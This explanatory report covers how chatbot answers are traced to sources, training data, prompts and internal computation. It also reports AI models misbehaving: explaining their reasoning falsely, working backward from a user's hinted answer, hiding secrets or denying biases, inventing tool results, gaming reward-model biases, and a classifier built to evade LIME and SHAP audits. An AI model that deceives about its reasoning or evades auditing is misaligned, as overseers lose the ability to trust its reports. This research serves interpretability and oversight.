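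Neither recall nor precision measures whether the source is correct. If the search retrieves an expired agreement and the chatbot reports it accurately, both scores are 100% even though the customer gets a wrong answer. They also don't measure omissions, so a reply that cites the rule against refunds but leaves out the exception for hospital stays can get a perfect score.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

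A citation can be correct without being faithful. Suppose a model has learned in training that banks often charge £12 for a late payment. It writes "£12" from memory, then finds the same figure in a passage of its input and cites that passage. The passage supports the statement but did not cause it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

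The customer may not care whether the model read the agreement or answered from memory, because she can check the £12 either way. The bank has more reason to care, because a model that answers from memory may keep quoting £12 and citing the agreement after the bank has cut the fee to £10 and updated the document. The bank can test for this by giving the model a copy of the agreement with a different fee and checking whether its answer changes.

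Wallat and colleagues used a different test, adding irrelevant text that should not have affected the citations. They gave Command R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents, real questions that people had typed into Google, with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then copied a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it at the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage, it had probably matched words instead of relying on what the passage said.

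When the researchers pasted the phrase into a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% when they pasted it into a relevant passage that the model had not previously cited, and 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else. These percentages cover only the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer, about two thirds of the total. The experiment tested only one model.

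*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) showed a further weakness in the 55% figure by adding a control. A passage that the model already cites for one sentence will probably be cited again whether or not anyone pastes words into it. In the paper's version of the test, the model still cited such passages somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases after the change, compared with 100% without it, so the pasted words did not raise the citation rate.

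The control rate for relevant but uncited passages is zero, because without the pasted words the input is identical to the original. Khan and Bhuyan tested these passages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Command R+, and pasted in four words from each statement. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and had cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its input.

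The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, though one in eight is closer across all three sets. The models, the pasted text and the scoring all differed from those behind the 57% for Command R+, so these lower figures do not show that models have improved.

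Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. These agents moved their citations about as often as the original model. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, but could have missed a smaller one. A provider that wants faithful citations apparently has to reward them directly.

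Neither experiment examined a model's internal computation. If pasting four words into a page is enough to make the model cite it, that shows the model chose the citation carelessly, but the answer itself may still have come from the original passage. The pasted words can also look like evidence, and a hurried human reader who saw "Heath Ledger plays the" below a paragraph about the Joker might cite that page too.

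### Audits from 2023 to 2026

Most audits check only whether the cited sources are real and support the answer, since outsiders can check this without knowing how the model used the sources.

Liu and colleagues published an early study of citation accuracy in 2023. They put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Based on human annotators' judgments, citation recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. The responses that seemed most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that engines which copied closely from their sources cited them accurately but often included text that did not answer the question. The products have changed so much since then that the figures are mainly of historical interest.

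*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review, reports a February 2025 test of whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

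Some tools named the wrong article, as DeepSeek did for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Others identified the article but linked to a copy on another site, to the publisher's homepage or to a page that did not exist. When asked for 200 links, Grok 3 gave 154 that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave both more right answers and more wrong answers than the free versions, because they declined to answer less often.

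The Tow Center admits that people do not normally use chatbots this way, and it ran each query only once. Its 60% error rate is for finding a known article, so it does not mean that 60% of the citations in ordinary answers are wrong.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested chatbots on 30 questions about the news that audiences had asked. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 responses in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

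Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing figure, and without it the average would have been about 18%. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In 42% of its responses, Gemini gave no link to any specific page. It also often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" with a link to another outlet or no link at all. The test may have encouraged these attributions, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

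All four assistants sometimes cited pages that did not contain the claim. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave many figures that appeared in neither of its two sources. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles under its answer but referred to only three. The other six included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Finland's Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". Other answers presented satire as fact.

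The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over their content. Their journalists also knew which assistant they were rating. Still, anybody can verify that a link is dead or that a page lacks a figure. The study also found that, on the BBC's own questions, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier test to 37%.

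#### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

The most detailed recent audit covers AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of their medical answers, puts their audience at 2.5 billion people a month. For Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a program entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split them into 98,020 separate claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages:

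| Result | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. |
| The pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
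| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | The company AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

Overall, 11.0% of claims lacked support. People who rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts agreed with 98. About 42% of the Overviews had support for every claim, so most contained at least one unsupported claim.

The 11.0% is probably too high. The program could not read most social media pages, so it counted a claim as unsupported even if a cited YouTube video confirmed it. If every doubtful claim in an Overview with such a source were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also inflate the figure, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the program read them.

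The support rates for AI answers of 51.5% in 2023 and 89% in 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the two studies measured support differently. Liu and colleagues checked whether a sentence's own citations supported it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited, and the median Overview cites eight. A reader who opens only the link beside a claim may therefore not find support for it there. The questions also differed, and about half the searches in 2026 concerned sport.

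Google's choice of sources is opaque. Google describes the citations as drawn from top web results, but 29.8% of the websites that Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. These extra sources were no less credible than the others, according to ratings of news sites. Better sources did not reliably produce better-supported claims, so Google cannot fix unsupported claims just by choosing better websites.

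#### Research assistants and propaganda

Research assistants vary more in how often their sources support their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 difficult research tasks. On that benchmark, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, based on questions from Perplexity's users, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Such tests usually don't check separately whether the cited URL exists.

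According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, no benchmark yet checks every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. Journalists have partly tested how chatbots handle unreliable sources. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the American radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, but AI summaries above search results did worse. So chatbots can handle bad sources well, though some cite a sanctioned Russian outlet.

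### Tracing an answer to training data

When a model answers from memory, it has no retrieved document to cite. Researchers have two main ways to search its training data for the text it learned from.

Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if the training data were different. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the answers, but nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead estimate what adding a text would do. In the standard formula, a training text *z* has the influence

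I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here *L(z)* measures how badly the model predicts the text, and *f* is the quantity to explain, such as the score of "cannot" after "We". ∇ shows how each changes when the weights change slightly. *H* is a table that describes how the weights interact during training. A positive result means adding the text would make "cannot" more likely.

The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied had 52 billion weights, so *H* would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries. No computer can store that many, so they used an approximation. They found that in larger models the influential texts had more abstract connections to the answer. Surprisingly, a text's influence dropped almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

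Later researchers have questioned how reliable such estimates are. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because of approximation error but more fundamentally because a change in the weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of removing training examples or giving them more weight.

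*Under the Influence* (2026) evaluated the method on the data from a model's main phase of training. The texts it found were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were trying to explain. If the bank asked why its model refuses refunds, it might get a list of documents about credit cards, some of which never mention refunds.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, propose a way to identify the training texts that influenced a model's answer. They adjust the model slightly towards and away from that answer, then measure which training texts it predicts better or worse as a result. Their method outperformed earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call the general task of data attribution an open problem.

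OLMoTrace takes a much simpler approach and looks for identical wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the training data. For the largest of these models, that means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
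2. It keeps the longer and more unusual ones, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and the answer.

OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds on average to search the training text, because the developers sorted the text in advance so that the program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a name in a directory. When OLMo generated the statement that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace displayed training documents containing the same words, often with the address of the original web page.

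OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating the documents it retrieves as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A model can learn a fact from a hundred differently worded pages and then happen to phrase it like a page that had little effect on the answer. A common sentence such as "We cannot refund this fee" may appear in thousands of documents, from which OLMoTrace would pick ten at random. It can also miss a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where it fell far behind a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens.

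Outsiders cannot apply either approach to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OLMoTrace needs the complete training data, and influence functions also need the weights. Most developers who publish a model's weights do not publish its training data, so outsiders usually cannot apply either approach to those models. Gemini has offered a button that looks for web pages similar to its answer, but those pages may not have been in its training data and may be newer than the model. A provider could run a tracing tool itself and share the results, which might help in a case like the false murder story about Holmen. But even if the search found no matching text, the model could have reworded or combined several reports.

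A link to the current card agreement is more useful to the customer with the £12 fee than any of this. If the agreement allows refunds after a hospital stay, she can prove the chatbot wrong without knowing anything about its training. She still won't know why it refused her. The model may have misread the agreement, ignored it or followed an instruction in the system prompt, and the link would be the same in each case.

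## Tracing an answer to the prompt and to the model's internal computation

The bank can separate some of these causes with only black-box access by changing one part of the model's input and sending the whole input again. The provider can also inspect the model's internal computation as it produces the answer. Neither approach relies on what the chatbot writes about itself.

### Varying the input

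In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people the smallest change that would have given them a different decision. For example, a rejected borrower would learn that she earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a change, a program looks for the altered input *x′* that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

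Here *f(x′)* is the model's output for the altered input, *y′* is the output the person wanted, and *d* measures how far the altered input is from the original input *x*. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*.

For a chatbot, the altered input is an edited prompt. Anyone who can send the edited prompt can check the explanation, but a single refusal usually has several counterfactual explanations. A bank's chatbot might not have refused if the bank had deleted its instruction not to promise refunds, if the search had retrieved this year's agreement, or if the customer had written in standard English. All three can be true at once, and a bank that reports only the second hides the most serious one, which is that the refusal depended on the customer's English.

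LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), gives every part of the input a score. It works as follows:

1. Split the input into parts, such as words or sentences.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of parts deleted.
3. Send every copy to the model and record the output, for example the probability of a refund.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
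5. Fit a simple linear formula to the results.

The formula is

output ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where *zᵢ* is 1 if the copy contains part *i* and 0 if it does not. The weight *wᵢ* is that part's share of the responsibility. The real model is far more complicated than this, but LIME assumes that a linear formula describes it well enough close to one particular input.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such scores help people spot a bad model. They deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its results to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after LIME highlighted the snow. The number who named snow as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25.

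Shapley values divide the responsibility by a stricter rule. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used explanation method called SHAP on it. Suppose the bank varies two parts of the prompt. Part A is the customer's sentence "I was in hospital", and part B is a retrieved passage which says that the bank may refund late fees when the customer had a good reason. The bank sends each combination many times:

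| Parts in the prompt | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| A only | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.90 |

Parts A and B together raise the probability by 0.70. Deleting A from the full prompt lowers it by 0.30 and deleting B lowers it by 0.60, for a total of 0.90. Adding A alone to the empty prompt raises it by 0.10 and adding B alone raises it by 0.40, for a total of 0.50. Neither total equals 0.70 because each part has a larger effect when the other is present.

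Shapley's rule averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of parts that leaves out part *i*, *n* is the number of parts, and *v(S)* is the probability of a refund when the prompt contains only the parts in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. With two parts there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

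φ_A = ½ (0.30 − 0.20) + ½ (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.20

φ_B = ½ (0.60 − 0.20) + ½ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

The shares now add up to 0.70. Of that, 0.20 comes only from the combination of A and B, and the rule splits it equally between them.

These shares explain why a refund is likely, but not why a particular customer was refused. Even with both parts in the prompt, the chatbot refuses one customer in ten, and which one depends on the random draw. The shares are also estimates. If the bank samples 100 replies for each combination, the margin of error on A's share is about 0.08.

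### When the answer is a paragraph

The calculation needs four versions of the prompt for two parts and 2ⁿ for *n* parts, which is over a million for 20 sentences. Software therefore samples orders at random, but even 200 orders of a 1,000-word prompt take about 200,000 requests. Scoring whole sentences or documents instead of single words takes fewer requests but is less precise.

The bank also has to decide what to measure, because the chatbot produces a paragraph rather than a single number like a credit model. The bank could measure how likely the model is to write exactly the same reply again, but for a reply of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, that chance is only about 0.5%. It also falls when the model rewords its refusal, so the method may report which parts of the prompt affected the style rather than the decision. The bank could instead have a second model sort the replies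 into refunds and refusals. That measures the decision, but the second model makes mistakes, and the sorting ignores everything else in the reply, such as a wrong deadline for appeals.

The parts of a prompt can also interact. A prompt with 1,000 parts contains 499,500 pairs, and a single share of responsibility for each part cannot show which pairs matter. If two retrieved passages both rule out refunds, deleting either one may change nothing, so someone who tests only single deletions would conclude that neither passage caused the refusal. Shapley values would divide the responsibility between them, but the bank could not tell from the shares that it must fix both.

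Deleting parts of a prompt produces text that no customer would write. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from questions a model could answer. In one example, the question was what Tesla spent Astor's money on. When only the word "did" was left, the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. A model's behaviour on such fragments may reveal little about how it handles a normal question.

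ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these drawbacks. It is designed to find the sentences in a model's documents that led to a given statement. Like LIME, it deletes random sets of sentences and fits a linear formula, but it assumes that only a few sentences matter, so about 32 altered prompts were often enough. Its developers also used it to find text that an attacker had planted in a document. For the bank, this is better evidence than a citation because it tests whether the passage affected the answer, although it measures only how likely the model was to write those particular words.

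### How these explanations go wrong

An explanation can misrepresent the model. Rudin's objection to imitations applies to LIME, because its linear formula may fit poorly even close to the original input. Shapley values have a different weakness. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that SHAP and other methods whose shares add up to the whole change can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a reasonably flexible model's output responds to a small change in one input. In the bank's case, B's share of 0.50 comes from comparing prompts with and without the passage, so it does not show what would happen if an employee reworded the passage.

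Explanations can also be unstable. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that LIME and SHAP could give quite different explanations for nearly identical inputs, even when the model's prediction hardly changed. Different methods also give conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had come across such conflicts in their work. The interviewees had no agreed way to resolve them and tended to go with a method they liked or knew well.

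Nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary answer, so researchers check these methods by planting a known cause, as in the hint tests, or by deleting the words a method scored highest and seeing whether the answer changes. But the deletion test uses the same kind of unnatural prompts that the method used to produce its explanation, so both may share an error.

A dishonest operator can exploit those prompts. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that judged people by race on real data but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial data that LIME and SHAP use to produce explanations. The explanations then often attributed the classifier's decisions to the harmless rule. A vendor could similarly build a chatbot that behaves differently when it detects messages with missing words, so an auditor should also test with complete, natural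 messages.

It can be hard to tell a fault in the explanation from a fault in the language model. Mohammadi (2024), in *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values*, applied the method to models' choices in simulated experiments. Words that carried almost no information had a disproportionate influence, which he calls "token noise". He treats this as a warning against using language models as stand-ins for human subjects. A bank might see the same result for "the" or "please" in a customer's message. Before concluding that the model is at fault, the bank should check whether the effect persists when it replaces the word with a natural alternative instead of deleting it.

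The simplest comparisons, such as running the same prompt many times with and without a suspicious sentence, are the most reliable. They can give the bank good evidence that the sentence matters in that prompt, but they don't show how it has this effect or whether it would do so in other conversations.

### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers trace an answer to the model's internal computation by studying activations, the numbers a model computes in its layers between reading a prompt and choosing a token. Individual neurons, the units that produce many of these numbers, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas, a rhyme or a harmful request.

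In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced answers to the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained a replacement model, which imitates the original but does much of its computation with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labeled features by looking at the texts that activated them most.

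For a given prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature promotes or suppresses other features or the final answer. The replacement model never matches the original exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The researchers deleted nodes that had little effect on the answer and grouped related ones by hand.

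One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas. These, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". A direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had partly memorised the answer.

This was still only a hypothesis, because the graph describes the imitation. To test it in Claude itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had accompanied the original answer without causing it, the swap should not have produced California's capital.

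A provider could use the same procedure on the refused refund. If the graph contained features for "customer in hardship" that pushed towards a refund and stronger features for "never promise" that pushed against it, an engineer could suppress the second group and see whether the refusal disappeared. Unlike deleting a sentence, this would leave the prompt intact. The procedure would also show whether the model had represented the hospital stay at all.

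### What the graphs revealed about arithmetic and invented answers

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out the last digit, using features that act like an entry in a memorised table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately acquired its method of adding as training adjusted its weights. A customer who asks how the chatbot calculated her interest may therefore get a false explanation even when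 the total is correct.

In another test, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot compute that cosine on its own. When a user suggested that the final result was 4, Claude worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8. Its written reasoning presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. A hint test would show that the suggestion had changed the answer, and the graph also shows how.

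The researchers also studied hallucination. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and subjects, suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stayed active and Claude said it did not know. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features and Claude answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named a sport at random.

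A natural error followed the same pattern. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although Claude could not reliably name his papers. Suppressing those features eventually made Claude decline to answer.

This suggests how a bank's chatbot might invent a policy. Late fees are a familiar subject, so the topic may suppress the features that would otherwise make the chatbot reply that it doesn't know this bank's rule. Nobody has shown this for a bank's chatbot, however, and the evidence for Claude is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

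An answer can also have more than one internal cause. The researchers studied a version of Claude that others at Anthropic had deliberately trained to follow the biases of a flawed reward system, including one towards chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features representing the reward system's biases contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to vegetables. Ordinary recipe features, which training had linked directly to chocolate, contributed more. If OpenAI's goblins had a similar origin, removing one cause might have left another in place.

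### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so their examples make the method look more reliable than it is. They write that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs don't explain attention, which a language model uses to move information between tokens, for instance from a retrieved passage to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, describes a replacement for a different component, the layers that process information at each token. The graphs copy the attention patterns from the original model. In the cosine example, they showed what Claude did with the user's suggestion but not why it used the suggestion. This is a particular problem for the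 bank, because the unexplained attention patterns may be why a chatbot follows a planted sentence and ignores its system prompt.

Tracing also takes skilled labour. According to the researchers, when the method works, a trained person can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, and checking it takes longer. If the bank's chatbot gives 500 customers a year a wrong answer about fees, tracing every case would take 500 to 1,000 hours and, at the researchers' success rate, produce a useful explanation for about 125 of them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, still treat intervention as the best available standard because it does not depend on the explanation being right, but they agree that it does not scale.

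Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem in a model with their method should only modestly reduce suspicion that one exists, because the method could easily have missed it.

### Turning activations into text

Because graphs take so much work to read, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Each oracle was trained on about a million examples. Each example was a question about the instructions in the system prompt, a yes-or-no question about a text, or a request for the words just before or after the activations.

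The researchers tested the oracles on models that hid something. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining a model's internals. For models that followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. A third group had learned to adapt their answers to the user's gender and to deny knowing it. This is close to the bias a bank should worry about, since such a model would deny the cause of its answers if a customer asked. On one of the three tests, however, the oracle did worse than a simple trick that needs no access to the activations, such as getting the model to complete the sentence "The secret is".

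Oracles have two weaknesses that make these scores hard to interpret. The first is that an oracle may reconstruct the conversation from the activations and then answer from that text alone, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. Its answer could then be correct but add nothing about the model's computation beyond what a reader could learn from the conversation. The second is that many answers are too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers.

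Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, need no prepared questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the recovered activation is close to the original. The usual score is

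share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average activation scores 0. Šekrst and Geld report scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. Each autoencoder reads a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

The descriptions have helped engineers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. The researchers then found training examples in which somebody had translated the question but not the answer. In another case, Claude ignored the output of a tool researchers had rigged and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated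 that it was relying on that answer, and attribution graphs confirmed this. If a bank's chatbot ignored the current card agreement, the bank would face a similar question about what the chatbot had relied on instead.

The method did less well in a harder test with no such clues. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an exercise in which an auditor had to find the hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions but without the training data, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

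### Do the descriptions describe anything?

Critics object to the way training rewards the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. Suppose the verbaliser writes, "A customer asks about a late fee after a hospital stay, and the model is inclined to refuse because of its instructions." The fee and the hospital stay may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation accurately, so the claim about the instructions could be false and barely lower the score.

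*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a system by Chalnev that describes a model's internal activations in words. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple statistical classifiers were better at determining what the same activations represented. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that with more training, such descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details.

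Anthropic accepts much of this. It says the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes contain made-up details, such as a phrase that appears nowhere in the conversation. Anyone can catch these by rereading the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them with other methods.

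The dispute is partly about how much that confirmation proves. In one case, the descriptions indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Like the Texas test, this was an intervention. Other cases are less clear. According to the descriptions, Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When researchers made the tests more realistic, the measure changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that the measure would also have changed if the activation merely recorded that a prompt looked artificial, without any belief about being tested.

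Researchers disagree about whether better training can solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but they became vague when the same reward was applied throughout training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) is more pessimistic, reporting that rewarding well-founded claims raised the score only by changing which sentences the score counted. It proposes training the model under study so that its activations become easier to read. Both papers may be right, because Bazzani and Mossing measured claims that a judge could check against the text, which are the easier ones.

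Bazzani and Mossing also tested a question close to the bank's. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square. In a final question, the square marked a wrong option. When the model got this question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to work out the cause from a description of the activation. None of their improvements to the autoencoder clearly helped with this task, and neither did training beyond an early stage.

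They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested methods for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that use activations, including these autoencoders, did no better than one that used only the conversation. Deleting a sentence and resending the prompt is therefore still the better way for the bank to test whether that sentence caused a refusal.

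The descriptions are more promising for detecting information that the model has picked up but does not mention. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an essay writer's native language when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay. A provider might use this to check whether a model has inferred a customer's background from her English, although that would not show that the inference affected her refund. The researchers also gave the model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. It sometimes invented a result without disclosing this, while the descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". Results on this test varied greatly between training runs, so the descriptions cannot yet serve as a hallucination detector.

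### The change of direction by December 2026

The largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering models to problems where it could measure practical progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

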